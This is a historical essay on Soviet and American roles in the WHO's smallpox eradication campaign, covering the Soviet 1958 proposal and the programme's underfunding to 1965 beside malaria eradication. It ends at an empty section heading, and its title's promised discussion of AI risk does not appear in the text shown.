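# United States–Soviet cooperation in smallpox eradication and what it implies for cooperation on AI risk

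## What was smallpox eradication, and what did it require of governments?

Smallpox eradication was the permanent, worldwide end of natural cases of smallpox, an infectious disease that had killed people for more than three thousand years. It was the first disease that people deliberately eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, led the campaign. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958, the United States gave it serious support from 1965, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

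Public health officials distinguish eradication from two lesser aims, control and elimination. Control reduces the number of cases. Elimination ends the spread of a disease in one country, which must then keep guarding against its return from abroad. Eradication ends the spread everywhere, so every country can stop guarding against the disease.

*Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), the WHO's official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, is the fullest account of the campaign. Its five authors all took part in the events. Donald Henderson, an American physician, headed the WHO's smallpox unit from 1966 to 1977. Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet physician, advised African governments on smallpox for the WHO and later became one of its assistant directors-general. All five had access to the archives, but they were also writing about their own work, which matters most where they judge officials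 who had doubted it.

### The disease and the vaccine

The variola virus, which caused smallpox, spread from person to person, mainly through close contact, and patients could infect others only once they had the rash. Each generation of cases appeared ten to fourteen days after the last. Outbreaks therefore grew slowly, and health workers who arrived late could still stop them, as Henderson explains in the history's chapter on *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*.

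Variola major, the severe form of smallpox, killed a fifth or more of unvaccinated patients, while variola minor killed about one in a hundred. Young children were the most likely to die. According to *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, 26.5 per cent of unvaccinated patients in six Indian states died in 1974 and 1975, as did nearly 46 per cent of those under five. Many survivors had deep, permanent facial scars and some went blind, but one attack gave lifelong immunity.

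Nobody knew at the time how many people caught smallpox. Governments reported 131,776 cases in 1967, but historians estimate that there were 10 to 15 million that year, with 1.5 to 2 million deaths. Evidence from Nigeria supports a gap this large. Investigators there counted children with pockmarked faces, used the count to estimate the number of infections, and found that rural health services had reported 1.3 per cent of them.

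A smallpox vaccine had existed since 1796, when the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that a mild virus from cows could make people immune. A successful vaccination usually gave complete protection for at least five years, and in developing countries it cost about ten US cents. But older vaccine spoiled quickly in tropical heat, and many people who had received it were not immune. Freeze-dried vaccine, which stays potent in hot climates without refrigeration, solved this problem once laboratories could make enough of it.

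Eradicating a disease takes more than a cheap vaccine. Smallpox had no animal host, whereas yellow fever, which also has a vaccine, can return from the animals that carry it. Nobody carried smallpox for years without symptoms, as people can carry tuberculosis. Smallpox was also easy to detect, because villagers could recognise the rash themselves and people infected without a rash did not pass the virus on. Polio, by contrast, paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, so a district without paralysed children may still have the virus. In *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the history, Henderson calls smallpox's combination of features unique among human infections.

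When the campaign began, scientists were still partly assuming that smallpox had no animal host. In 1970 doctors in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zaire found people with monkeypox, a related disease with symptoms just like those of smallpox. Researchers needed most of the decade to conclude that it spread too poorly between people to replace smallpox.

The WHO's plan combined mass vaccination with surveillance and containment. The vaccination target was at least 80 per cent of the population, which the planners chose because they thought a well-run campaign could reach it. For surveillance and containment, health workers looked for cases, traced each one to its source, isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around them. This could end an outbreak even where much of the population had no protection.

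### What smallpox cost the countries that were free of it

By the 1950s smallpox was no longer endemic in the industrialised countries, meaning that it no longer kept spreading there without new cases from abroad. Travellers still brought in cases, called importations, from endemic countries, so the industrialised countries kept vaccinating.

In 1968, some two decades after its last endemic cases, the United States spent about $150 million on protection against smallpox. Doctors and clinics gave 14.2 million vaccinations that year. More than 8,000 people needed medical attention for complications, 238 went to hospital and nine died. Most of the remaining cost came from lost working days and from checks on ships and travellers. Henderson puts the yearly cost for all industrialised countries at $350 million, though he assumed a cost of 25 cents per person outside the United States. His figure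 for developing countries, more than $1 billion, is rougher still, because nearly all of it is an estimate of what the people who died would have earned.

Small outbreaks set off very large reactions. A traveller from Mexico brought smallpox to New York in 1947, and nine people caught it. The city vaccinated 6.3 million people within a month, and six of them died from the vaccine. When smallpox reached Stockholm in 1963, it caused 27 cases and four deaths. Swedish health workers vaccinated some 300,000 people and recorded 77 serious complications. *Smallpox in Non-endemic Countries* records 34 outbreaks from imported smallpox in Europe between 1959 and 1974, with 573 cases and 90 deaths. One of the larger outbreaks, in Moscow, began with a passenger from India and reached 46 cases. Britain and West Germany kept special isolation hospitals on standby. During a West German outbreak in 1970,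 some garages refused to sell petrol to cars with number plates from the affected town.

No government acting alone could end the expense of protecting its people from smallpox. The United States could vaccinate its population indefinitely, and infected travellers could still arrive by air. It could safely stop vaccinating only when the last endemic country had eliminated the disease and everyone else believed that it had.

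Eradication was more urgent for some endemic countries than for others. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, the common form of smallpox was the milder variola minor, and health officials had to deal with other diseases that killed far more people. An eradication campaign in these places was partly for the benefit of other countries.

### How the World Health Organization worked

The WHO was the one place where governments could agree on such a campaign, but it had little power over them. Its governing body is the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting at which each member state has one vote. An Executive Board advises the Assembly. Governments choose the Board's members, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The Director-General heads the staff. Marcolino Candau, a Brazilian, held the post from 1953 to 1973. He drew up the budget, which the Assembly seldom altered,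 and could later move money between programmes. Henderson quotes a scholar of international organisations who described the Director-General as "an initiator, controller and vetoer". Candau's doubts about eradication were therefore influential.

The World Health Organization had six regional offices under its Geneva headquarters. Member states also elected the regional directors, who therefore had their own political support and did not simply take instructions from headquarters. Most regional offices waited for governments to ask for help. This suited ordinary health projects, but smallpox eradication needed neighbouring countries to act at roughly the same time.

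Money for the campaign came from several sources. All member states paid compulsory shares into the WHO's regular budget, which from 1967 included about $2.4 million a year for smallpox. Donors also made voluntary contributions of cash or goods, such as vaccine, and often restricted them to a particular country. Bilateral aid went directly from one government to another, outside the WHO's accounts. The regular budget was small relative to the need, but it could cover expenses that donors would not. In western and central Africa, for example, American rules barred the United States from paying for petrol and vehicle repairs, so the WHO paid for them.

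A vote in the Assembly committed a government to little. About 80 per cent of the delegates in 1967 came from health ministries, which were often politically weak, while finance and planning departments decided how money was spent. In rich countries, a separate agency usually handled foreign aid. The WHO had, in Henderson's words, "no authority, other than that of moral suasion", to make a country start a campaign or pay for one. India, which was reporting more than a third of the world's cases, decided in December 1966 to end its vaccination campaign, and the WHO could only urge it to work out another plan. Ethiopia declined to begin a campaign until the end of the decade.

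Some governments took no part in the WHO, so it had little chance to persuade them. In 1966 the People's Republic of China, North Korea and North Vietnam were outside the organization, and South Africa had stopped participating. Until the 1970s the WHO could barely find out whether these countries had smallpox.

### From 59 endemic countries to none

When the Assembly adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, nobody had a reliable list of endemic countries. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* later reconstructed one, with 59 countries and territories that held 59 per cent of the world's population. By 1967 the number had fallen to 31, with 31 per cent of the population.

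| Continent | Endemic countries and territories, 1959 | Their population (millions) | Endemic countries and territories, 1967 | Their population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34 | 198 | 23 | 216 |
| Americas | 6 | 115 | 1 | 89 |
| Asia | 19 | 1,421 | 7 | 774 |
| Total | 59 | 1,735 | 31 | 1,079 |

The WHO cannot take credit for all of this decline. China ended smallpox by 1961 through its own campaign, which accounts for much of the fall in the Asian figure. Several other countries on the 1959 list were already close to eliminating the disease. The remaining countries included India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Nigeria and Ethiopia, where distance, poverty or war made the work much harder.

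Eradicating smallpox required governments to admit that they had it, and some would not. Iran and Iraq suppressed reports in the early 1970s, and an epidemic that began with an importation into Iran spread through Iraq and Syria to Yugoslavia, where 175 people fell ill. In 1976 the Somali authorities told the WHO of a few imported cases in Mogadishu when they knew of many more. They kept WHO staff from visiting patients' homes or leaving the capital, and six months passed before an effective national campaign was in place.

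The last natural case came out of that epidemic. Origins, a history magazine, tells the story of Ali Maalin, a hospital cook and part-time vaccinator in the Somali town of Merca who had not been vaccinated himself. He guided a group of infected children to an isolation camp, and the investigators who traced the children's contacts missed him. His rash appeared on 26 October 1977. Doctors treated him first for malaria, then for chickenpox. He recovered, and nobody caught the disease from him. Historians call his the last *natural* case because two people in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox from a laboratory the following year.

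Other countries then needed proof, because a government that stopped vaccinating on a false assurance would leave its children exposed. The WHO sent commissions of independent scientists to formerly endemic countries at least two years after each country's last known case. In 1974 Indonesia told its commission that members could go anywhere, see any records and question anyone. Most governments followed Indonesia's example and granted the same access, which was a considerable concession at the time. A global commission concluded on 9 December 1979 that smallpox was gone, and the World Health Assembly declared its eradication on 8 May 1980.

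### The Cold War setting

The Soviet Union was absent from the WHO for most of the agency's first decade. In February 1949 it and two Soviet republics with their own seats, Ukraine and Byelorussia, announced by telegram that they were leaving. They complained of the expense and of poor results in disease control, according to a newspaper report, *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations* (1949). Brock Chisholm, the Canadian Director-General, refused to accept the resignations and replied that it was too early to judge an organisation only months old. Other communist governments in Eastern Europe followed the Soviet example, and the WHO carried them all as inactive members. In July 1955 the N.Z. Press Association, in *World Health Organisation*, reported that the Soviet Union had announced it would resume its part in the agency. The official history dates its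 return to 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev was pursuing peaceful coexistence, his policy of competing with the West without war. The Soviet Union therefore missed the debates of 1953 to 1955, in which the Assembly rejected Chisholm's proposal to eradicate smallpox.

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, made a new proposal for eradication to the Assembly in Minneapolis in 1958. The member states adopted it unanimously a year later but gave it very little money. In the years that followed, the Soviet Union supplied vaccine to India and several other countries under bilateral agreements, and in 1965 the United States committed to a campaign in western and central Africa. In 1966 the Assembly voted funds for an Intensified Programme with a target of ten years, and work began on 1 January 1967. Western and central Africa were free of smallpox by the middle of 1970, and Brazil, the last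 endemic country in the Americas, by April 1971. Refugees returning to Bangladesh after its war of independence brought the disease back there in 1972. The campaign in Asia lasted until October 1975, when Bangladesh had the world's last natural case of variola major, as *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980* recounts. Health workers contained Ethiopia's last known outbreak in August 1976, but the disease had already spread to Somalia, where it ended in October 1977, ten months after the target date.

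## Why did the Soviet Union propose global eradication in 1958?

### Brock Chisholm's failed proposal

Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first Director-General, proposed worldwide smallpox eradication to the World Health Assembly in 1953, his last year in the post and five years before the Soviet Union did. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, he thought individual governments shaped too much of the WHO's work by their own needs. Its founders had expected the Assembly to set programmes for the whole world and to fit each country's requests into them. Chisholm wanted a campaign that would matter to every member state, and he chose smallpox. He asked for about $131,000 a year for five years.

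Delegates from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Pakistan, objected. They said that smallpox was a regional or even local problem and that nobody knew enough about it. The British delegate thought the task too vast and complicated, and doubted that a campaign would "add to the prestige of the Organization".

The Assembly passed the idea to the WHO's regional committees. Only the committee for the Americas showed enthusiasm; governments there had agreed on their own eradication programme in 1950. In 1954 some delegates asked why certain countries still had smallpox after major vaccination drives, and nobody could yet answer well. Marcolino Candau, Chisholm's successor, then wrote to every member state offering help with smallpox control, and received two requests for consultants. In 1955 the Assembly merely urged governments to vaccinate, where necessary, as part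 of their ordinary public health work.

The same Assembly adopted the worldwide eradication of malaria almost without dissent, although it was far more expensive and much less certain to succeed. The official history attributes the difference in support partly to the fact that many senior health officials had started out in mosquito control. The insecticide DDT was also new and exciting, while smallpox vaccine was 150 years old.

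Soviet delegates were absent throughout these debates. When Viktor Zhdanov brought his own proposal to the Assembly three years later, he did not mention Chisholm's plan, and he did not know about the programme in the Americas.

### The Soviet campaign and Zhdanov's career

Zhdanov had a domestic example. Vaccination had been sporadic in imperial Russia, but in 1919 Lenin signed a decree that made it compulsory for the whole population. The Soviet authorities enforced the decree energetically and stopped the spread of smallpox by 1936. *40 Years without Smallpox* points out that they did so across deserts, mountains and tundra, and among dozens of nationalities with different customs and religions. The historian Erez Manela writes in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) that the Soviet leadership celebrated the achievement as evidence of the regime's legitimacy.

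Zhdanov had no part in eliminating smallpox from the Soviet Union. He was born in 1914, the son of a country doctor in what is now eastern Ukraine, and qualified in medicine at Kharkiv in 1936, the year Soviet smallpox transmission ended. *Viktor Mikhailovich Zhdanov and the eradication of smallpox* (Popov, Capasso and Naraeva, 2022) describes his early work on epidemics in the south of the Soviet Union, which included quarantine measures against diseases from abroad. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on infectious hepatitis and became head of an epidemiology institute in Kharkiv in 1948.

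Zhdanov took charge of national communicable disease control in 1951 and was deputy health minister from 1955 to 1960. He moved to the Ivanovsky Institute of Virology in Moscow in 1961, and later chaired a state council on molecular biology that had ties to Soviet weapons research. Works in Progress' *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* (2020), a popular account, credits him with leading the Soviet campaigns against smallpox and Guinea worm, a parasite people catch from drinking water. But the Guinea worm campaign in Soviet Central Asia ended in 1932, when he was eighteen.

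He studied those campaigns and asked whether the Soviet Union could repeat them with other diseases. He and a colleague, Timakov, published on the question in 1952. The reasoning was partly financial. A government that spent more on a disease for a few years, and got rid of it, could then stop spending on it. Smallpox didn't fit this reasoning, because the Soviet Union had already eliminated it and was still spending money on it.

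### The proposal in Minneapolis

*The World Health Organization (WHO)*, a chapter in the United Nations' yearbook for 1957, reports that Soviet delegates returned to the World Health Assembly in May 1957 after eight years away, as did those of Albania, Bulgaria and Poland. The Soviet government therefore had a year between its return and its proposal at the Eleventh Assembly, which opened in Minneapolis on 28 May 1958. Manela mistakenly calls the 1958 Assembly the first to which the Soviet Union had sent a delegation since the WHO's founding.

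According to WHO papers cited in *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020), the Soviet government quietly showed a first draft of its proposal to supporters on the WHO's staff on 6 March 1958. The draft recommended a special section at WHO headquarters to help member states with smallpox control. The final version, which the Soviet delegation tabled on 6 June, omitted this recommendation.

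Zhdanov began his report by complimenting his hosts with a quotation from President Thomas Jefferson, who had written to Edward Jenner in 1806 that later generations would learn of "the loathsome small-pox" only from history. In the WHO's records, the quotation reads that the peoples of the world will learn of "this disgusting smallpox disease only from ancient traditions", presumably because it had been translated into Russian and back into English.

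Zhdanov then argued for eradication on practical grounds. Smallpox harmed the countries that had it and was expensive for the others because cases were imported. The Soviet Union had stopped transmission in a very large and varied country, so other governments could do the same. He considered smallpox much easier to eradicate than any other infection. If all the endemic countries acted together, every country could eventually stop paying to protect itself.

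Zhdanov recommended compulsory vaccination throughout the endemic areas, starting in 1959, with freeze-dried vaccine. He also recommended the Leicester system, named after the English city where many residents had resisted compulsory vaccination. Health officers there relied on finding cases quickly, isolating the patients and disinfecting their homes. Manela reads this as a substitute for compulsory vaccination in places where compulsion was impossible, while the official history presents it as a way to speed up the whole campaign. The system was close to the surveillance and containment that the WHO later depended on, although Zhdanov gave it a minor place and included the "eradication of flies".

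Zhdanov's timetable was much too optimistic, as natural transmission continued for another nineteen years. In the report he said that the world could be rid of smallpox within ten years. In the draft resolution the Soviet delegation allowed four or five. Governments would prepare vaccine and train vaccinators from 1958 to 1960, vaccinate the main endemic areas in 1959 and 1960, and complete the campaign in 1961 and 1962. The two figures are roughly consistent, because Zhdanov expected smallpox to be "practically eradicated" as a public health problem after five years and gone altogether after ten. The draft resolution did not mention the Leicester system.

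### A study in 1958 and a commitment in 1959

A committee of the Assembly debated the proposal on 11 and 12 June. Nearly every speaker liked the idea. The delegates of Ecuador and the Netherlands thought smallpox eradication as important as malaria eradication and perhaps more feasible. Sudan's delegate pointed out that only the WHO could coordinate work between neighbouring countries. The Australian and Swiss delegates were more cautious and wanted the Assembly to withhold its approval until every endemic country had committed the necessary resources.

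As a compromise, Ireland and New Zealand proposed amendments to have Director-General Candau study the campaign's financial, administrative and technical implications. The Assembly adopted the amended text as resolution WHA11.54, in which it also asked him to report progress to the next Assembly. The member states kept the Soviet timetable as a recommendation to governments. They also accepted the Soviet cost argument, declaring that the world was already spending more on controlling smallpox than eradication would cost, although nobody had yet given them an estimate for eradication.

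In January 1959, Candau's staff calculated that 977 million people lived in endemic areas, excluding China, and that vaccinating all of them at ten cents each would cost $97.7 million. National governments would run the campaigns and pay most of the cost. The WHO planned to spend about $190,000 on smallpox in 1960.

The Twelfth Assembly discussed eradication in Geneva in May 1959. Zhdanov told the delegates that the Soviet Union was making 100 million doses of heat-resistant vaccine a year and could make three times as many. He now thought two or three years might be enough. Several delegates supported him, and the Americans did not speak. South Africa's delegate said he could not judge whether worldwide eradication was practical without knowing the situation in other countries, but he supported the resolution.

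The delegates adopted resolution WHA12.54 unanimously. They emphasised "the urgency of achieving world-wide eradication", recommended that endemic countries start programmes as soon as possible, and told Candau to provide for the work in future budgets. They set no deadline and approved no special funds. Nobody mentioned the gap between $97.7 million and the WHO's smallpox budget, or asked for voluntary contributions to close it. The operative paragraphs did not mention reporting cases or containing outbreaks.

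Later writers often merge the votes of 1958 and 1959. Works in Progress reports that Zhdanov's 1958 speech immediately won unanimous support for the global campaign. Even Bhattacharya and Campani, who describe the Irish and New Zealand amendments, date the announcement of the programme to 1958. There is some reason for this, since several WHO regional offices and governments began surveys and planning soon after the Minneapolis meeting. But the difference matters for judging what Soviet diplomacy achieved. In 1958 the member states were willing to commit the WHO only to a study. They adopted the goal of eradication a year later, when doing so cost most of them nothing.

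### What the Soviet government wanted

Soviet delegates publicly justified their proposal by citing imported cases and the cost of vaccination. Historians have inferred that the government also wanted prestige on its return to the WHO and an answer to the US-funded malaria campaign. The official history puts most weight on Zhdanov's own interest in eradication.

There is good evidence that smallpox imported from Afghanistan and Iran remained a problem for the Soviet Union, above all in the Central Asian republics. The country recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, or about 67 a year, nearly two decades after it had stopped transmission at home. The figure comes from a 1968 Soviet publication, but Soviet delegates had already acknowledged the problem in 1958. Bhattacharya and Campani call them "brutally honest" about their failure to keep smallpox out. The Soviet government would have had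 little reason to draw attention to this failure if it only wanted to show off its health service.

Imported cases explain why Soviet officials wanted smallpox gone from Central and South Asia, but not why they wanted a worldwide campaign. By January 1959 the Soviet government had offered help to Burma, Cambodia, Ghana, Guinea, India, Indonesia, Iraq and Pakistan. Neither Afghanistan nor Iran was on the list. Vaccination in Pakistan and Iraq might have reduced the smallpox that reached those two neighbours, but vaccination in Ghana could have done very little for Soviet Central Asia. Ghana and Guinea had been independent for less than two years, and the offers to them look more like ordinary Cold War diplomacy.

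Some accounts of Zhdanov's work also cite a more dramatic importation of smallpox, but it came too late to have prompted his proposal. In December 1959, a year and a half after the proposal and seven months after the unanimous vote, Alexey Kokorekin returned to Moscow from India with smallpox and died of it. The outbreak was the city's last and is the subject of a memoir by Zuev (2022) in *Memories*. According to Popov and colleagues, three people died, and the authorities imposed a quarantine and began vaccinating the general population. Popov and colleagues present the episode as proof that stopping smallpox had become imperative. It may well have strengthened Soviet impatience with the WHO in the years that followed.

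The argument that eradication would save money is equally well documented, because Zhdanov made it in his report and the Assembly copied it into its resolution. How much it mattered in Moscow is harder to say, because the savings were a long way off. In WHA11.54 the Assembly recommended that countries with compulsory vaccination continue it throughout the campaign, so the Soviet Union would have to keep vaccinating its own people while giving vaccine away, starting with 25 million doses. Zhdanov does seem to have believed in this kind of reasoning. In *Воспоминания коллег об академике АМН СССР Викторе Михайловиче Жданове*, a collection of colleagues' memories compiled by Uryvaev and Ershov, Ershov, who joined Zhdanov's institute in 1962, recalls him telling senior officials in the 1960s that medical research paid for itself, citing figures on smallpox and other vaccines. This suggests he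 thought the argument would persuade Soviet leaders, though the recollection concerns a period after the 1958 proposal.

The evidence that the Soviet Union sought prestige is circumstantial. Manela connects the proposal with Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence, and the setting is consistent with that. The Assembly was meeting in Minneapolis at the invitation of Senator Hubert Humphrey, who wanted to display American support for the WHO on its tenth anniversary. The Soviet delegation offered a plan based on a Soviet success, along with a gift of vaccine. It also made other proposals, including one on the health effects of atomic energy that the United States and 21 other countries co-sponsored. Science News' *Russia Asks War on Smallpox* (1958) reported the smallpox plan to American readers while the Assembly was still meeting.

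The historian Nancy Stepan has suggested that delegates backed the resolution because they wanted to welcome the Soviet Union back. Bhattacharya and Campani find this too simple, given the months of negotiation and the amendments. Stepan's explanation also concerns the motives of the other delegates, not those of the Soviet Union. If she is right, though, a returning member could expect a friendly hearing, and Soviet officials may have counted on one.

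Soviet governments had also often been willing to work on disease with institutions they otherwise distrusted. The Soviet Union accepted help from the League of Nations against typhus after the First World War and kept cooperating with it on public health through the 1920s, although it did not join the League until 1934. A proposal about smallpox was therefore a fairly safe way to become active in the WHO again.

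Manela's boldest claim is that the proposal was "a Soviet move to seize the initiative" from the malaria campaign. The United States financed much of that campaign and used it to gain influence in poorer countries, and he argues that it had no role for the Russians. This is plausible, and the timing fits, since the American government had given the WHO $5 million for malaria in 1957. But his account of how the Soviets saw the campaign relies on a later history of the WHO, and some evidence points the other way. At the same Assembly in Minneapolis, the Soviet delegation promised DDT and technical experts for malaria eradication. An American briefing paper from September 1959, which Manela cites, advised officials to "welcome further Soviet support" for such multilateral work, and "further" implies that there had already been some. The Soviet Union may have wanted its own campaign alongside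 the American one, but it was also willing to help with malaria.

The chronology best supports Zhdanov's own interest as the explanation. He was publishing on the elimination of diseases in 1952, three years before the WHO adopted malaria eradication and five years before the Soviet Union returned to the Assembly. The official history's statement that the initiative "originated with Professor Zhdanov himself" is consistent with this work, which he wrote well before the idea offered any diplomatic advantage.

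The statement calls for some caution because the history's authors were Zhdanov's colleagues in the eradication campaign. One of them, Ivan Ladnyi, spent his last years as deputy director of an institute under the Soviet health ministry, according to the WHO's notes on the authors. The authors also report that Zhdanov had not known about the programme in the Americas, which they could hardly have learned except from him or someone close to him. Their account of where the idea came from may therefore be his own.

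The memoirs of Zhdanov's colleagues do not settle the matter. Svetlana Marennikova, a smallpox specialist whom he recommended for a WHO expert group in 1958, credits him with that year's proposal. Nikolai Izmerov, who handled foreign relations at the health ministry, describes Zhdanov winning a sceptical Assembly over to eradication with a calm speech full of economic calculations. But Izmerov sets this scene in New Delhi in 1961 and believes the Soviet Union first raised the subject there. He joined the department only in December 1960, so he could not have seen how the original proposal came about.

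Izmerov is more useful on procedure, which he saw himself. Before an Assembly, specialists at a Moscow institute analysed the WHO's programmes and budget and drafted the delegation's resolutions and speeches. Zhdanov then checked their facts and insisted on clear language, and the other delegates deferred to him. If the ministry worked the same way in 1958, the proposal was Zhdanov's idea, but government staff also helped produce it. As a deputy minister, he could not have given away 25 million doses of vaccine or offered Soviet help to eight countries on his own authority, so someone above him must have agreed to it.

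We do not know who that was or which of these reasons persuaded them. Manela's account of 1958 and 1959 relies on WHO records, American government papers and published Soviet works, while Bhattacharya and Campani reconstruct the negotiations from the WHO's side. Neither account draws on Soviet state archives for the decision itself.

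## Why did the programme make little headway between 1959 and 1965?

When the World Health Assembly adopted smallpox eradication in 1959, the WHO was four years into a much larger campaign against malaria, which the United States heavily funded. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, the WHO spent about $108 million on malaria between 1959 and 1966, or 27.2 per cent of all the money at its disposal. It spent about $2.4 million, or 0.6 per cent, on smallpox.

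### The American-backed campaign against malaria

Malaria eradication depended on DDT, which stays poisonous for months on a sprayed wall. Most mosquitoes that carry malaria rest on a nearby surface after biting someone, and those that landed on a sprayed wall died before they could infect anyone else. In 1951 scientists began to report mosquitoes that could survive DDT. Supporters of eradication argued that this was a reason to hurry, since a worldwide campaign might finish before resistance spread. The Assembly accepted their argument in 1955, although the campaign left out sub-Saharan Africa.

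Sixty-three countries had malaria eradication programmes by 1958, and 700 million people lived in their malarious areas. The WHO increased its malaria posts from 84 in 1955 to 577 in 1960. Governments and international agencies spent an estimated $1.4 billion on malaria eradication between 1957 and 1967.

Manela argues that the smallpox programme existed "largely on paper" in these years because it lacked American support. This fits the WHO's accounts, but the United States did not consistently oppose eradication. It gave bilateral aid to smallpox programmes in Bolivia, India and Iran, and in 1963 its delegate asked the WHO to spend more on the disease.

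The malaria campaign also became more expensive for countries that had not chosen to support it. Voluntary contributions fell in 1962, and the WHO made up the difference from its regular budget, transferring $2 million that year, $4 million in 1963 and nearly $5.4 million in 1964. The Soviet Union therefore helped pay for malaria eradication through its compulsory contributions to that budget. In 1964 the WHO spent $75,000 of the same budget on smallpox.

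### One medical officer in Geneva

The WHO hired one medical officer and a secretary, based in the Virus Diseases unit at headquarters, to coordinate smallpox eradication worldwide. Malaria eradication had 28 professional staff at headquarters, and leprosy had five. When the medical officer left in June 1963, the WHO gave the work to another staff member, who did it part-time.

No WHO regional office had anyone who worked only on smallpox. By 1965 the WHO had sent five full-time advisers, one each to Liberia, Bolivia, Afghanistan, Kenya and Mali. A sixth worked part-time in Nepal. The six countries had fewer than 40 million people between them, and none of their programmes made significant progress. Bolivia stayed free of smallpox, but it had no cases when its adviser arrived.

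With so few staff, the WHO knew little about the disease it had promised to eradicate. It did not try to work out where smallpox was endemic until 1963, four years after the vote, when it counted 44 countries. Of these, 14 were running eradication programmes, 22 had plans but had not started them, and eight had done nothing.

In late 1964 and early 1965 the WHO sent investigators to Afghanistan, Burma, Mali and Nigeria. Bhattacharya and Campani found that the investigators in Afghanistan doubted whether local medical officers were committed to the programme. WHO headquarters removed such criticism from the draft reports because it might have made support harder to win. In Mali, officials considered smallpox less important than measles, which they were already vaccinating against with American help.

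### Complaints at the Assembly

Soviet delegates raised the slow progress at successive Assemblies. In 1960 they questioned the WHO's figures on smallpox and asked for special surveys. In 1961 V. N. Butrov pointed out that the WHO's annual report did not mention smallpox in its chapters on Africa and the Americas. Svetlana Marennikova asked for a special allocation in 1962, and complained that the WHO had not accepted all the specialists the Soviet Union had offered. P. M. Kaul, an Indian assistant director-general, replied that the campaign needed vaccinators and better organisation more than it needed experts.

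The best-known complaint came in May 1965, when M. A. Akhmeteli of the Soviet Union said that malaria eradication seemed to have been the WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox eradication "rather a foster child". By then many other countries shared this complaint. Sir George Godber of the United Kingdom told the same meeting that the WHO should concentrate on smallpox instead of "some more ostentatious programme", meaning a proposed world health research centre.

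The delegates were less united about who should pay. In 1961 Carlos Quirós of Peru proposed a specific budget for smallpox, like the one for malaria. Director-General Candau said he did not see what purpose it would serve. The chairman, W. A. Karunaratne of Ceylon, noted that the Assembly had just committed funds to malaria for three years, and that smallpox might require higher contributions from governments. Peru withdrew the proposal.

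The American delegate, C. L. Williams, reopened the question of funding in 1963. The WHO had estimated that eradication needed only $10 million in outside help, but it planned to spend $227,100 in 1964. Williams wanted the money to come from the WHO's regular budget so that the campaign would not have to wait for donations. Several African delegates agreed, but Bhattacharya and Campani report that the proposal did not win a majority.

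In 1964 the Soviet Union and the United States were among six sponsors of a resolution that asked for a comprehensive plan. The Assembly adopted it with amendments and told Candau to cover shortages of vaccine and equipment from the regular budget, "if necessary at the expense of lower-priority activities". He then proposed spending less than $200,000 on smallpox in 1966.

In May 1965, the same month that President Johnson publicly backed eradication, the US delegation changed its position on funding again and opposed a special smallpox budget. American policy was that the WHO should give technical advice, while supplies should come from other UN agencies, bilateral aid and voluntary gifts. Williams introduced the resolution asking Candau to seek contributions once more. Soviet and American delegates could therefore agree that the programme was too slow without agreeing on how to finance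 it.

### The 1963 appeal for vaccine

Voluntary gifts had already proved inadequate. By the end of 1963, five years after the WHO opened a special account for smallpox, donors had given $7,880 in cash and 32 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, 25 million of them from the Soviet Union. The official history's complete list of gifts to the account from 1958 to 1966 includes one from the Soviet Union, in 1958, and none from the United States. The Soviet government was giving India far more vaccine than it gave to the account, but under a bilateral agreement.

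India needed still more vaccine. It had begun a national vaccination campaign in 1962 and expected to be short of 50 to 100 million doses a year, even with the Soviet supply. In April 1963 the WHO's regional director for South-East Asia warned headquarters that the organisation had "pushed a government into a vast programme" and would be morally responsible if the programme failed. He added that an earlier circular asking for vaccine and vehicles had brought practically no response.

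Candau made an emergency appeal that June. Fifteen countries pledged about 15 million doses, but the WHO had accepted only about 6.6 million by February 1965, according to the history's list of pledges.

| Result by February 1965 | Countries | Doses (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | United Kingdom, Switzerland, Madagascar, Japan | 6.6 |
| Failed quality tests | Peru, Egypt, France, Cambodia | 4.4 |
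| Passed tests, paperwork incomplete | Chile | 0.35 |
| Awaiting samples or results | Bulgaria, Yugoslavia, Tunisia, Colombia, Pakistan, Portugal | 3.6, plus an unknown amount from Portugal |

The WHO's procedure for testing donated vaccine was part of the problem. A reference laboratory had to examine samples from every batch, and it waited until it had enough to make testing worthwhile. Donors often waited six to eighteen months for the results. Some manufacturers sent the vaccine to other customers in the meantime, and the process had to begin again. But the tests were necessary, since nearly a third of the promised vaccine failed them. Even if all the promised vaccine had passed, it would have covered less than a third of India's minimum shortage for one year.

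### Why malaria eradication faltered

The malaria campaign still looked fairly successful in the early 1960s. Between 1959 and 1966, the share of people in malarious areas who lived where the campaign had reached its last two phases, after routine spraying had stopped, rose from 26 to 59 per cent. Most of this progress came in countries with fast-growing economies, or where mosquitoes bred for only part of the year. Elsewhere, governments had to keep spraying for longer than they had planned and could not easily afford it. Heavy use of DDT also encouraged resistance in mosquitoes, and critics attacked the insecticide for harming wildlife.

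Managers had few alternatives to DDT because they had assumed that it was sufficient and that success depended on good administration, so they had neglected research into other methods. Doubters had also been discouraged. Wilbur Downs, who studied malaria in Mexico in the early 1950s, recalled telling officials there that the clay in adobe walls broke down DDT. He said that Fred Soper, the American who directed the WHO's regional office for the Americas, responded by putting both hands around his neck and shaking him. Downs's superiors later closed his project. A WHO committee that reviewed 42 national malaria programmes in the mid-1960s found satisfactory progress in 12.

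The malaria eradication campaign's difficulties hurt smallpox eradication. Donors lost confidence in the WHO's judgement. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had paid for much of the malaria work and would not support a second mass campaign. Its director told Candau in 1962 that it would help only where smallpox vaccination was part of ordinary health services. Many health officials resented the malaria services, which paid better and often answered directly to the head of state. Malaria workers visited every house and could have looked for smallpox too, but in most countries they refused to do any other work.

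### Candau's doubts

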